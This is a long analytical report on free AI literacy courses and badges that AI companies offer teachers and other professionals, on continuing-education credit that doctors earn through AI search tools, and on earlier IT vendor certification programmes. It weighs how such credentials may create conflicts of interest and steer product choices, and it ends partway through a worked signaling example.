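# AI Literacy Credentials Run by AI Companies and Their Influence on Professional Judgment

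## What AI literacy credentials are and which professional decisions they can affect

An AI literacy credential is a record, usually digital, that someone has completed a course or passed a test in using artificial intelligence. Colleges, government agencies, employers and trade associations issue these credentials, as do the companies that build and sell AI. These companies now train teachers, doctors and other professionals, often for free and often on their own products. Those professionals then decide, or advise on, whether a school or clinic uses AI and whose product it buys, so a company that trains them may gain some influence over its future customers. Researchers have measured little of this influence for AI so far. Two older practices have longer records: IT companies' certification of computer specialists, and drug companies' funding of continuing medical education (CME), the courses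 through which practising doctors earn the credits they often need to keep a licence.

A schoolteacher might spend a few evenings on a free online course about AI in the classroom. The course was made by a company that sells a chatbot, and its exercises run on that chatbot. After a short quiz, the teacher receives a digital badge and adds it to an online profile. Some months later, the principal wants to buy one AI tool for the whole school and asks the only staff member with a credential in the subject. The teacher recommends the chatbot from the course. It may well be the best choice for the school, but it is also the one the company hoped for, and nobody at the school can easily tell whether the teacher recommended it on its merits or because of the course.

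### Who stands behind the badge

*Credential Resources*, a US Department of Labor guide for job-training agencies, defines a recognised credential as an attestation of qualification or competence issued by a third party with the authority or expertise to do so. The department says product makers can be issuers if they use a valid and reliable assessment, and gives Microsoft, Novell and Sun certifications as examples. A company that certifies people in its own product is a third party to the learner and the employer, but hardly to the product.

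A certificate records that the holder completed a course, while a certification records that the holder passed an assessment of competence, which the Department of Labor expects to be rigorous. People often confuse the two terms. ANAB, an American accreditation body, lists further differences in a comparison written for food-safety credentials. Certifiers start from an analysis of the job and the skills it requires, while certificate providers start from the learning objectives of their own course. A certification expires unless the holder renews it, and the certifier can revoke it. A certificate generally does not expire, which is a problem in a field where the products change every few months. Certificate courses may also test what they taught, so including a quiz does not make a course's badge a certification.

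Accreditation is an outside authority's approval of the body that teaches or certifies. ANSI's *Certification vs. Certificate* explains that ANAB accredits both courses that end in a certificate and bodies that certify people, but holds them to different standards. The Department of Labor warns that some valuable credentials from product vendors have no accreditation, and it advises people to look for other signs of quality, such as recognition across an industry. A lack of accreditation is therefore weak evidence against a course, though it leaves the buyer with one less outside check.

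An issuer can give a badge for either kind of achievement, so the word alone doesn't show which kind was recognized. According to Third Way's *Driving Without a Map*, microcredentials and course completions, usually earned online, are the fastest-growing part of the credential market and among the least consistently defined. The US Department of Education's *Strengthening Recognized Postsecondary Credentials in Career and Technical Education* (2026) cites a count of nearly two million credentials on offer. A principal can hardly tell from the teacher's badge what the teacher did to earn it.

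In the teacher's case, the AI company filled every role, so the badge is a vendor-run AI credential, meaning one that a company selling AI products designs or issues. In company-funded training, the AI company pays, but another organization, such as a union or a university, designs the course and issues the credential.

| Role | The teacher's badge | Company-funded training | Independent certification |
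|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the content | AI company | Union or university | Certifying body |
| Teaches | AI company | Union or university | Anyone, or the candidate alone |
| Examines | AI company, by quiz | Union or university, if there is a test | Certifying body |
| Issues | AI company | Union or university | Certifying body |
| Pays | AI company | AI company | Usually the candidate or employer |

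Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) describes a mixed arrangement in the United Kingdom, where companies write short courses, a public benchmark sets out what such courses should contain, and people who finish them earn a government-backed badge. Another way to divide the roles is to let people take a test without taking any particular course. The Department of Labor's *Promoting High-Quality Industry-Recognized Credentials* (2026) favours this because people learn in many ways, including on the job. Separate tests also mean that the examiner no longer decides where candidates study.

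### What AI literacy includes

AI literacy is the knowledge a person needs to use AI, judge its output and decide when not to use it. Published definitions differ mostly in emphasis. The Department of Labor's February 2026 framework defines it as a foundational set of competencies for using and evaluating AI responsibly, with a focus on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Its five content areas are how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. Under the framework, workers should evaluate output by checking claims against trusted sources, looking for missing steps and faulty logic, and asking whether the result suits the purpose.

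The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is a framework for schools, but several of its competences fit working adults with little change. Learners should be able to decide whether a task calls for AI at all. In one exercise, pupils consider everyday tasks and walk to corners of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure", then defend their choice and change corners if persuaded. Learners should also be able to accept, revise or reject AI output and justify the decision. Rowe's (2026) announcement of the final version, also titled *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, adds that refusing or limiting AI can be a responsible and informed choice.

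A course that covers only prompt writing teaches part of AI literacy, whatever its title. The Department of Labor's framework also mentions where human input remains essential, though its advice to workers starts with trying an AI tool on routine tasks. The school framework treats choosing to refuse AI as a separate competence.

### Three decisions

Professional judgment here means the decisions a professional makes on behalf of a pupil, patient or client, including three that AI adds.

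One professional decision these credentials can affect is whether to use AI for a task. A teacher planning a lesson on essay writing, for example, has to decide which steps, if any, pupils should hand to a chatbot. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that accounts of AI literacy for teachers include deciding where the technology belongs in a lesson as well as understanding it.

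Another decision is which product to use. The school framework includes a related competence on choosing an AI approach, but its exercises mostly compare rule-based systems, such as thermostats, with systems that learn from data. Choosing between two companies' chatbots depends instead on price, privacy, fit with the school's existing software and how hard it would be to switch later. A professional could do well on the whole framework and still have no practice in making that choice.

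The last decision is when to trust the output. People can over-rely on AI by accepting wrong output, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct output. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than it deserves, makes over-reliance more likely. A good course should reduce both errors, since one that merely made people more suspicious would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

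### Conflict of interest

The standard worry about company training is that it creates a conflict of interest, a concept medicine has defined with some care. In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment or actions concerning a primary one. The chapter draws on the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who explained conflicts in these terms in 1993. Primary interests are the purposes of the professional role, such as the welfare of patients, the integrity of research and the quality of medical education. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends.

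Secondary interests are mostly legitimate, and the committee objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship. The committee does not assume that money corrupts more than they do.

In the school, the primary interest is the pupils' education. The teacher has modest secondary interests, such as a line on a CV, some standing among colleagues, and perhaps gratitude to the company. The company has a much larger secondary interest in making sales. Wanting to sell is proper in ordinary business, but when the company educates professionals, the quality of that education becomes the primary interest and sales a secondary one.

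A conflict of interest is a risk that exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. Saying that the teacher has one describes the teacher's situation and does not accuse the teacher of bad advice or bad faith. For the same reason, a teacher who says "I would never let a free course sway me" still has a conflict, even if the statement is true. The committee looks at circumstances instead of motives because outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. It finds the decision itself no easier to judge, because the people affected often lack the knowledge, and those who have it may see the mistake only after the damage. Many decisions are also close calls with respectable arguments on each side, and a choice between two competent chatbots is likely to be one of them.

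One could fairly object that the company paid the teacher nothing, and that a course that improves teaching is arguably a gift to the pupils. The committee would reply by citing social science research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing. It is uncertain whether a course influences people as a gift does, and the answer probably depends on what comes with the course. EdWeek Market Brief's *Educators as Ed-Tech Company Brand Ambassadors Raises Ethical, Policy Questions, Report Finds* covers teachers who represent education technology companies, a much closer tie than a badge from a free course. That arrangement raises doubts about whether these teachers choose products on educational grounds alone.

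### Four ways a credential could shape judgment

Conflict of interest covers only some of the ways company training might affect professional judgment. A teacher with no secondary interest, who feels no gratitude and wants no badge, could still recommend the only tool the course taught. Four routes of influence are worth separating because they affect different decisions and would need different remedies.

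People who have practised with AI and earned a credential may use it more often. Xiao and colleagues studied a course in which 87 educators in higher education built 214 chatbots. It was not a vendor's course, since a university initiative ran it and the software came from a nonprofit. Thirty-six of the chatbots then reached students or staff, and other course participants used 63. The figures show that some coursework passed into real use, but not how much use the course caused, because there was no comparison group and the assignment required everyone to build something. Whether such use is good depends on the tool. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots with teaching safeguards improved learning and chatbots without them made it worse.

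Training can also build skills specific to one product, such as knowing its menus and templates. These lose their value with a rival's product, while transferable skills, such as checking a claim against a second source, keep theirs. The more of a professional's skills are product-specific, the higher the switching cost, meaning the money, time and relearning needed to move to another supplier. Lock-in occurs when that cost keeps users with a supplier they would otherwise leave. Product-specific teaching is hard to avoid because people learn AI best by using it, which requires some product. Hands-on use is the first teaching principle in the Department of Labor's AI literacy framework.

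The course in Xiao and colleagues' study shows how far a platform can steer habits. It taught the components of a good prompt (the chatbot's role, the context and the workflow to follow) and strategies such as including worked examples, but the platform's starter template had a place only for the components. Role, context and workflow each appeared in 87 to 90 per cent of the educators' prompts, worked examples in 31 per cent, and an instruction to reason step by step in 2 per cent. Some of the gap may reflect what the chatbots needed, but the educators mostly did what the template made easy. These habits would carry over to another chatbot, so the finding is evidence that a platform's design influences its users, but little evidence of lock-in.

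The Department of Labor calls a credential portable when other employers, colleges or regions accept it, and it warns states against steering workers towards credentials that aren't portable. A certification in one company's AI could easily meet that definition if many employers use the product, but the skill it certifies would still lose value if the worker's employer changed supplier.

The third route is selection. A course can mislead by what its designers leave out, even if everything in it is true. A company's designers have little commercial reason to cover a rival's strengths or tasks that people do better unaided. They do have some reason to teach verification, since customers who are harmed by AI errors may leave. Interface observes that workplace training in general often puts productivity and tool use first, while responsible use also requires knowledge of limits, failures and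 possible harms. Some of the slant may therefore come from what employers want. Selection can affect all three decisions, because learners who have never heard the case for doing without AI, or for using another product, are unlikely to consider it.

The fourth route is through feelings. Goodwill towards the company would mainly affect which product a professional chooses. Confidence in their own competence would affect whether they trust its output, and a badge might raise confidence more than competence. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating scale and a test of 25 multiple-choice questions, both built on the same framework. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly. One group of teachers rated themselves well above what they could do, and another underrated themselves. A teacher's own sense of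 being good with AI is therefore poor evidence of skill, but a principal who asks for advice usually has little else to go on. The survey cannot show that courses cause overconfidence.

### Why professionals take company courses

This matters largely because company training has real advantages. It is usually free, and it may be the only training offered to a school with no training budget. It is also current, because the company knows what its product does this month, while a college needs time to approve a new syllabus. The Department of Labor acknowledges that education and training providers may be uncertain what to teach, how to assess it and how to keep up. It also plans to work with the many companies that have pledged to the White House to provide free AI education resources.

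Demand is rising too. The Department of Education encourages American states to bring AI certifications into career education, and European Union law requires organisations that provide or deploy AI to help their staff develop AI literacy. Interface reports that nearly a quarter of European workers already use AI for work, some of them perhaps without adequate training.

For many professionals, the realistic alternative to a company's course is no course. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, only a third of serving teachers reported any earlier learning about AI literacy. The paper's figures are inconsistent (it later gives 64.6 per cent for the 288 teachers in the main analysis, trainees included), but on either count more than a third reported none. Public courses are also unproven. Interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what the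 European law asks, and it advises against introducing a certification until there is a validated way to measure the skill.

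## The credentials AI companies offer teachers, doctors and other professionals

By December 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all offered teachers free AI training with a credential, although there was no validated way to measure AI literacy. Most of these credentials are certificates, even where the company first announced a certification. Doctors, by contrast, can earn official CME credit for using an AI search tool, without studying AI.

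### OpenAI

OpenAI tied its credentials to hiring from the start. In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, Simo (2025), who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced certifications at several levels and a jobs platform that would match employers with workers who know AI. She set a goal of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. Learners would prepare and qualify within ChatGPT. Walmart was the largest launch partner, and according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Creating a LinkedIn Competitor to Help You Find a Job*, its 1.6 million US employees would at first get the certifications free.

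Simo gave two different reasons for certifying people. Employers need to trust that a candidate is fluent in AI, and most of the companies OpenAI talks to want staff who can use OpenAI's tools. Skill with ChatGPT alone would satisfy those companies. Simo also admitted that retraining schemes have not always led to better jobs or higher pay, but expected this one to do better because employers would help decide which skills it taught.

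OpenAI (2025) launched the first two courses that December. AI Foundations, for workers in any trade, ran inside ChatGPT, which served as tutor, practice space and source of feedback. The pilot partners included Walmart, John Deere, Lowe's, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture, the health insurer Elevance Health and the Delaware governor's office. OpenAI also piloted certifications with Arizona State University and the California State University system. Finishing AI Foundations would earn a certification of job-ready skills, and completing further courses and a hands-on project would earn a "full OpenAI Certification". To help with standards, OpenAI brought in the course platform Coursera, the testing organisation ETS and Credly, which manages digital badges.

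OpenAI's wording has since become more modest. In June 2026 it put a course with the same name on OpenAI Academy, its free training site, and called the reward a certificate of completion (OpenAI, 2026). In September it introduced badges for learners who also score at least 80 per cent on a short test. It now tells Academy learners that these badges and certificates "are not certifications" and do not guarantee that the holder can take one later.

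A separate app, OpenAI Certified, still offers assessed courses inside ChatGPT. Coursera runs the courses and Credly distributes the credentials. OpenAI limits the app to invited organisations with an Enterprise or Edu account. A teacher acting alone can therefore earn an Academy badge, but not the credential closest to the original promise, which requires an employer or university that is a ChatGPT customer.

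The Academy has 14 courses, which take between 30 minutes and three hours and are free to anyone with a ChatGPT account. All but the longest, on AI strategy for leaders, centre on an OpenAI product. The course for teachers, AI for Educators, takes 45 minutes and covers using ChatGPT to plan lessons, make activities and assessments, and write to parents and colleagues. Employers can ask their OpenAI account team for reports on which staff have taken part.

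OpenAI is open about the commercial side of its courses. Its June announcement described learning as "part of deployment" and invited organisations that wanted the courses to contact sales. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Academy Adds Four Role-Based Learning Paths*, called the free courses partly a way to create demand, since people trained on OpenAI's tools are more likely to use its paid services later. That is a reasonable guess about the motive, but Blake had no figures on whether it works. Blake also thought that a scored test gives employers more information than a record of attendance, though it is not yet clear whether the badge means much to employers who do not use OpenAI's products.

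ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers, the other course from December 2025, is longer. It takes about five hours on Coursera and ends with a skills assessment and a certificate. Both instructors work for OpenAI. One of them, Pavco-Giaccia (2025), wrote that the course does not prescribe one right way to use AI and encourages teachers to rely on their professional judgment. But the course teaches them to use OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

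### What comes with OpenAI's training

The most valuable thing OpenAI gives teachers may be ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT for Teachers, a version for school staff, is free to verified US schoolteachers until June 2028. *OpenAI expands free ChatGPT for Teachers to 55 school systems* (Hall, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with more than 100 school organisations in 30 states to give over 300,000 educators and staff free access and training. OpenAI also announced a data privacy agreement spanning 16 states that gives districts a common framework for checking ChatGPT against their own rules on pupils' data. The agreement saves districts some legal work and makes ChatGPT easier to approve than a rival without one, regardless of which product is better.

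Teachers can get the free account without earning a badge, but the company offers the two together, so a district that accepts the offer gets a tool and the training for it from the same supplier. The company has also backed training that it does not issue itself, through a partnership with the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union. The partnership aims to reach 400,000 educators.

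The promised link to jobs is less developed. OpenAI's partners include Indeed, which runs a large job site, and Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. A spokesperson said in 2025 that OpenAI's own jobs platform could be ready by mid-2026 (Fortune, 2025), but it does not seem to have opened as of early December 2026. If it opens, a credential from OpenAI could affect which candidates employers see first on a site that OpenAI also runs. For now, holders can show the badge to employers like any other.

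Some people gain a teaching role as well as a badge. OpenAI is piloting a scheme in which schools, community groups and small-business networks nominate staff to learn the Academy's curriculum, pass an assessment of their teaching and then lead sessions themselves. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) describes the aim as helping these organisations build their own capacity to teach AI skills. A school might well prefer a trainer who knows its pupils to a visitor from OpenAI, but the trainer's standing among colleagues would then depend partly on knowing OpenAI's material.

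### Google

Google's main programme for teachers is the AI Educator Series, a set of very short sessions on using its chatbot Gemini and its research assistant NotebookLM. Google runs it with ISTE+ASCD, an American education nonprofit that publishes standards for teachers. ISTE+ASCD (2026) announced the three-year partnership in February and said the training would be available to all six million schoolteachers and college faculty in the United States. Google released the first batch of more than 20 sessions later that year and has added more every month since September.

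Google's sessions for schoolteachers last 10 to 15 minutes, and those for college faculty last 30 to 45. Teachers can take them in any order, alone or in a group, and each ends in a short quiz and a badge. Google designed the sessions to fit into a preparation period or a lunch break rather than an evening, which is an advantage over a five-hour course. Their length also limits what one badge can show, since 15 minutes is enough to learn one classroom use of Gemini and not much else. Google has encouraged people to collect several badges, and Magiera (2026), in *Start the year AI-ready with the Google AI Educator Series*, promoted a "Badge-a-thon" for September.

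On the page where teachers sign up for the badges, Google offers "AI literacy for every K-12 educator" (K-12 is the American term for schooling up to age 18). Further down the page, and in *Our commitment to make AI training available*, Google says the badges demonstrate AI literacy "with Google tools", which is the more accurate description. Google also says that the series teaches core concepts, critical thinking and responsible use, and is meant to help teachers guide their pupils. In the commitment, Google describes helping educators and their 74 million students use its AI tools.

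Google funds the series and has declined to say how much it costs, but Google and ISTE+ASCD describe its design differently. According to ISTE+ASCD's announcement, Google designs and delivers the programme with the nonprofit's support. Google calls itself the "technology partner" and says the two are developing the curriculum together. They had an earlier tie through Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which in 2024 announced more than $25 million for five education organisations. Google listed ISTE, now part of ISTE+ASCD, among them. The nonprofit brings expertise and standards that Google lacks, but because it is a paid partner, its name on the series is not the same as an outside body's approval.

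The series now reaches teachers through other people too. ISTE+ASCD runs one-hour webinars that prepare educators to lead sessions in their own school, district or university, and Google supplies slides and a guide to anyone who wants to teach one. In September 2026 Google.org committed $4 million to Digital Promise, another education nonprofit, to help equip teachers and faculty through the series (Johnson, 2026, *Expanding free AI training for educators*). Google then launched the series in Australia in November, with modules of 15 to 30 minutes (Harte, 2026, *Australian teachers lead the way*). Local trainers can adapt the material to their school and answer questions that a video doesn't cover, but a teacher who gets it through a colleague or a nonprofit has less reason to think of it as a company's course.

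### Enrolments, completions and goals

The table covers the OpenAI and Google programmes. The last column gives only people who signed up or took part, and leaves out targets.

| Programme | Designer | Issuer | Payer | Product used | Length | Enrolment figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Foundations (OpenAI Academy) | OpenAI | OpenAI, through the badge company Accredible | OpenAI | ChatGPT | 60–75 minutes | None |
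| AI for Educators (OpenAI Academy) | OpenAI | OpenAI, through Accredible | OpenAI | ChatGPT | 45 minutes | None |
| OpenAI Certified app | OpenAI, with Coursera | OpenAI, through Coursera and Credly | Open only to invited ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers | ChatGPT | Depends on the course | None |
| ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers | OpenAI | OpenAI, through Coursera | OpenAI makes the course and Coursera hosts it | ChatGPT | About 5 hours | 30,750 enrolled by May 2026 |
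| Google AI Educator Series | Google, with ISTE+ASCD | Google | Google | Gemini, NotebookLM | 10–15 minutes a session for schools, 30–45 for colleges | None |

Only one row of the table has a number, and it counts enrolments. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* page on Coursera does not list the number of people who finished. On that page, 98 per cent of reviewers liked the course, but there were only 601 reviews, about one for every fifty people enrolled. People who gave up early may be less likely to leave one. Even if everyone enrolled had finished and lived in the United States, the course would have supplied about 0.3 per cent of the 10 million certifications that OpenAI wants by 2030.

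The larger figures measure engagement, access or eligibility rather than credentials earned. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than four million people had engaged with the Academy's content in its first two years, up from the two million Simo had given a year earlier. "Engaging" could mean anything from finishing a course to watching part of a video. The 300,000 figure for the ChatGPT for Teachers scheme counts educators and staff to whom OpenAI and their school systems offer access and training. Google's six million is the number of American teachers and faculty who are eligible. One firmer figure is the attendance at OpenAI's AI Skills Jam, a workshop for school staff, which drew more than 1,600 people across eight cities.

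This doesn't mean the programmes have failed, since most are less than a year old and free online courses generally lose many of the people who sign up. OpenAI has not said how many Americans it has certified, so nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to its goal. It may have better evidence than it has released, because learners on the OpenAI Certified app must fill in surveys before and after each course. Comparing the answers would show whether learners felt more capable afterwards, but not whether their skills had improved.

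### Microsoft, Anthropic and the makers of classroom tools

Microsoft's stated goals are larger than those of either company. In July 2025 it launched Microsoft Elevate, pledged $4 billion in cash and technology over five years to schools, colleges and nonprofits, and said it would help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years. Elevate for Educators, the branch for teachers, offers training, credentials and membership of a community of teachers. Microsoft also has a scheme for 2,000 teachers in the Philippines.

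For years, starting well before generative AI, Microsoft gave keen teachers the title of Microsoft Innovative Educator Expert, which they could put on a CV and which brought them into a network of similar teachers. A title like this costs the company little and can mean a good deal to a teacher whose extra work otherwise goes unnoticed. It also makes the holder more like a brand ambassador than a badge from a short course does, because the holder joins a group that carries the company's name.

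Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed its 2025 AI Fluency course with two academics, Rick Dakan of Ringling College of Art and Design and Joseph Feller of University College Cork, using a framework the two had devised. The framework covers deciding what to hand to an AI, describing the task, judging the result and taking responsibility for it, none of which depends on Claude. Anthropic has also made versions for educators and students. The courses are free and end in a certificate of completion, and their licence lets other teachers adapt the material for non-commercial use. A college could therefore replace the Claude exercises with another product's, which it could not easily do with a course on ChatGPT's menus. Anthropic still pays for the course and issues the certificate, so the credential is still vendor-run.

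Smaller companies that sell AI tools for classrooms follow the same pattern. MagicSchool, whose software helps teachers write lesson plans and other classroom documents, offers free courses in its own product at several levels. It calls these courses certifications, though they are closer to certificates. They are still the natural place to learn the tool.

### Doctors: CME credit for asking questions

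Doctors can take general AI courses like anyone else, but AI companies have also entered the continuing medical education (CME) system that keeps doctors licensed. The main form of CME credit in the United States belongs to the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation. A doctor normally earns about one credit for an hour of approved learning. The AMA also recognises internet point-of-care learning, in which a doctor earns half a credit for looking something up while treating patients. This kind of credit is older than generative AI, and users of UpToDate, an online medical reference work, were earning it for their searches long before UpToDate had a chatbot.

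OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI, Doximity Ask and Healio AI now bring AI answers into this arrangement. The details differ from one tool to the next, but the process goes roughly like this:

1. The doctor signs in and asks a question that has come up in practice, such as whether to lower the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys.
2. The tool searches its sources and writes an answer with references.
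3. The doctor reads the answer and records how it applies to the patient or to future practice.
4. An accredited CME provider awards the credit, and the doctor keeps the record for the licensing board.

The third step is meant to turn a search into learning. Under the AMA's rules, the doctor has to start from a clinical question, identify relevant sources and describe how the findings apply to practice, but doesn't have to take an examination. The credit therefore shows that the doctor looked something up and thought about it. It doesn't show whether the answer was right or whether the doctor would have noticed a mistake. It also isn't an AI literacy credential, since the doctor is learning about medicine.

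The main accrediting body, the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education, approves the organisations that award credit rather than each search or answer. UpToDate, which belongs to the publisher Wolters Kluwer, has held its own accreditation, so the company that sells the reference work can also award credit for using it. Healio, a medical news publisher, belongs to the same group as Vindico Medical Education, an accredited provider. A company without accreditation has to work with an accredited body, such as a university or a medical education firm, which is then responsible for the quality of the activity.

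Generated answers make that responsibility harder to meet. The provider of a reference work could check its articles in advance, because every doctor who looked up a subject read the same text. An AI tool writes a new answer to each question, so the provider can vet the sources and test samples of the output but cannot review each answer before a doctor earns credit for reading it. Wolters Kluwer reduces the problem by drawing the answers in Expert AI from UpToDate's own articles, which doctors write and edit. A tool that draws on the wider medical literature leaves more of the checking to the doctor.

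The tools are also funded differently. Hospitals and individual doctors buy subscriptions to UpToDate. OpenEvidence is free to verified American clinicians and sells advertising, much of it to makers of drugs and medical devices. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, is free to its members and earns most of its revenue from drug companies and hospitals that pay to reach them. Healio sells advertising around its medical news.

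These differences affect what a seller gains from the credit. A doctor who earns credit on an advertising-funded tool has a reason to ask more questions there, which gives the company more chances to show advertisements. A subscription company gains because a hospital may find it harder to cancel a tool that its doctors use to meet licensing requirements. Both kinds of credit reward use of a particular product more directly than any teacher's badge does, because a teacher takes the badge course once, while a doctor can earn credit from the same tool week after week.

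Still, there is a good case for giving doctors credit for their searches. They learn about a problem they actually have when they need the answer, and many would otherwise fill their required hours with lectures remote from their own patients. They would probably do much of the searching anyway, so earning the credit takes almost no extra time. But if they would have searched without the credit, it may do little for learning, and its main effect could be on which tool they open. The size of that effect is unclear, because doctors might choose a tool for its speed or its answers and treat the credit as a small extra.

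### Lawyers and accountants

Most American states require lawyers to take continuing legal education, and accountants have a similar duty. Both professions usually earn credit through courses of a set length, and neither has anything as widespread as the half-credit doctors can earn for a search. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which sell AI research tools to law firms, also offer training that can count towards lawyers' requirements. Clio, whose software helps firms manage cases and billing, has a free certification called Legal AI Fundamentals.

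Accounting has an older scheme that resembles what OpenAI has planned. Intuit, which makes the bookkeeping software QuickBooks, offers accountants free training in the product through its ProAdvisor programme, and some of the training counts towards their continuing education. Those who pass an exam can call themselves certified and appear in a directory where small businesses look for accountants. The training covers QuickBooks, which now includes AI features, rather than AI in general. But accountants get training, a credential and clients from one company, and the clients who come through the directory are likely to use QuickBooks already. An accountant who often recommended other software because it suited clients better would have a good deal to lose.

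## What IT companies, workers and employers gained from vendor certification

Novell had a similar arrangement with resellers long before Intuit had one with accountants. In the 1980s Novell was a small company in Utah that sold NetWare, a program that linked office computers into a network. Few customers could install it, because someone had to fit a card in every machine, lay cable and set up a server. IBM kept thousands of field engineers for such work. Novell couldn't afford to, so it recruited independent resellers. Fisher's *How Novell Manages its Reseller Channel* describes a mixture of computer dealers, engineers whom the big manufacturers had laid off, and doctors and lawyers who wanted to computerise their colleagues' offices. They had to spend time and money learning NetWare before they were authorised to sell it.

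### From Novell to Microsoft and Cisco

Novell certified its first 47 instructors in 1986. A few years later it introduced the Certified Novell Engineer (CNE), a title for people who passed its exams in installing and maintaining networks. Novell (1996) called itself the pioneer of certification in the industry, though according to CertMag's *A short history of IT certification, Part 2*, the software company SCO had started a programme in 1985. In 1988 Novell had 32 instructors and a six-month backlog for its courses, so it began licensing other firms to teach them. By 1995 about 1,400 centres were training 600,000 students a year, though people who took several courses may have been counted more than once.

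Microsoft followed in 1992. Its best-known title, Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer (MCSE), required several exams on running Windows networks. About 35,000 people held it in autumn 1997 and nearly 280,000 by June 2000. Cisco, which makes the equipment that routes traffic between networks, set up a ladder of titles from Associate to Expert. By 2000, dozens of other companies and trade associations had programmes.

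The main source on the scale of IT certification is *A Parallel Postsecondary Universe* (Adelman, 2000), a report for the US Department of Education. It estimated that about 1.6 million people had earned some 2.4 million IT certifications by early 2000, roughly half of them outside the United States. The totals are partly guesswork, because nobody kept a central register and the testing companies treated their figures as trade secrets. The number of different certifications had grown from one or two to more than 300 in a decade. By August 2002 it had passed 670, according to a count published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

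These programmes divided the work differently from today's short AI badges. The vendor decided what the exam covered and issued the title, but a separate testing company gave the exam. About 3 million such exams were taken across the industry in 1999. Candidates could take a licensed course, study a book or rely on experience. Using a separate company meant that an outsider checked who was taking the exam, but it did not make the exam neutral between products.

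The companies also ran programmes in schools. The Cisco Networking Academy, a four-semester programme whose credits counted towards Cisco's entry-level title, had nearly 3,200 sites in 59 countries by 2000, most of them in schools and community colleges. Microsoft had a similar scheme in 129 American high schools, where the teachers had to pass Microsoft's exams themselves. Adelman could not find out how many students enrolled or finished, though two Cisco sites that gave figures had 50 students each. From the syllabus, Adelman judged that Cisco's students learned about its own products and also general networking, such as the protocols computers use to exchange data.

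### What each side got out of it

Certification gave Novell a sales and engineering force that it didn't have to employ. In the mid-1990s Novell had about 1,100 salespeople and engineers of its own, while its resellers had around 150,000. Customers also called the resellers first when something broke. Novell's education division also contributed to profits, with students paying $3,000 or more for a course. The head of that division believed that people who understood the product would use it, and Novell credited its certifications with helping its products win acceptance around the world. This is the company's own account, and NetWare's market share of nearly 70 per cent had other causes, one being that it was the first reliable product of its kind.

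Workers got proof of skill that an employer in another city or country would recognise, and they didn't need a degree to earn it. In Microsoft's surveys of its own certified professionals, the share without a bachelor's degree rose from 19 per cent in 1996 to 37 per cent in 1998. People who had earned the MCSE reported spending an average of 216 hours preparing for it. In the 1997 survey, employers had covered the whole cost of certification for 57 per cent of respondents, and about a third had paid for everything themselves. Workers could use a certification with a new employer more easily than with a different product. Banyan, another maker of network software, had certified about 900 people by the end of 1998 and left the business within two years.

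Employers got a way to sort applicants when they needed more network staff than they could find. Adelman read about 3,500 job postings in the *Washington Post* between April 1998 and April 1999. One in eight mentioned an IT certification, usually as a plus, while one in five mentioned a degree. A recruiter at a careers fair told Adelman that a degree reduced the risk of a bad hire somewhat, while experience reduced it immensely.

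Novell (1995) also reported that managers rated 9 per cent of their network staff "very capable" before the CNE and 58 per cent after it. The increase can't show how much the certification added, because the staff had also gained experience in the meantime, the survey had no comparison group, and Novell had an interest in the result.

### When a credential tells an employer something

An employer who writes "MCSE a plus" can't directly see how good each applicant is. The economist Michael Spence modeled this problem in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). He used education as the main example, but the reasoning fits any credential. In the model, workers know more about their own ability than employers do. Spence (1981) later noted in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* that differences in ability may not be evident even for some time after hiring, so employers go by imperfect indicators.

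Suppose a skilled network technician is worth $50,000 a year to an employer and an unskilled one $30,000, half of all applicants are skilled, and the job lasts one year. Employers compete for staff, so they pay each worker what they expect that worker to be worth. With no credential, everyone gets the average, $40,000. Now suppose there is an exam that a skilled person can pass for $5,000 in fees and time, while an unskilled person would need months of study and several attempts, at a cost of $25,000. Employers come to expect credential holders to be skilled, so they pay them $50,000 and everyone else $30,000.

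The title is now worth $20,000 in extra pay. A skilled person can get it for $5,000, while an unskilled person would have to spend $25,000, so only skilled people take the exam, and employers are right to expect that title holders are skilled. The exam can inform employers even if it teaches nothing, because the extra pay is more than a skilled person spends to pass and less than an unskilled person would. If passing cost both the same, any extra pay that attracted one would also attract the other.

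In the last column of the table, someone puts the exam answers on sale, and the unskilled person's cost falls to $6,000.

| | No credential | Exam works | Answers on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a skilled person | – | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost to an unskilled person | – | $25,000 | $6,000 |
| Who takes the exam | – | Skilled people | Everyone |
| Pay with the title | – | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Pay without it | $40,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
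| Skilled person keeps | $40,000 | $45,000 | $35,000 |
| Unskilled person keeps | $40,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |

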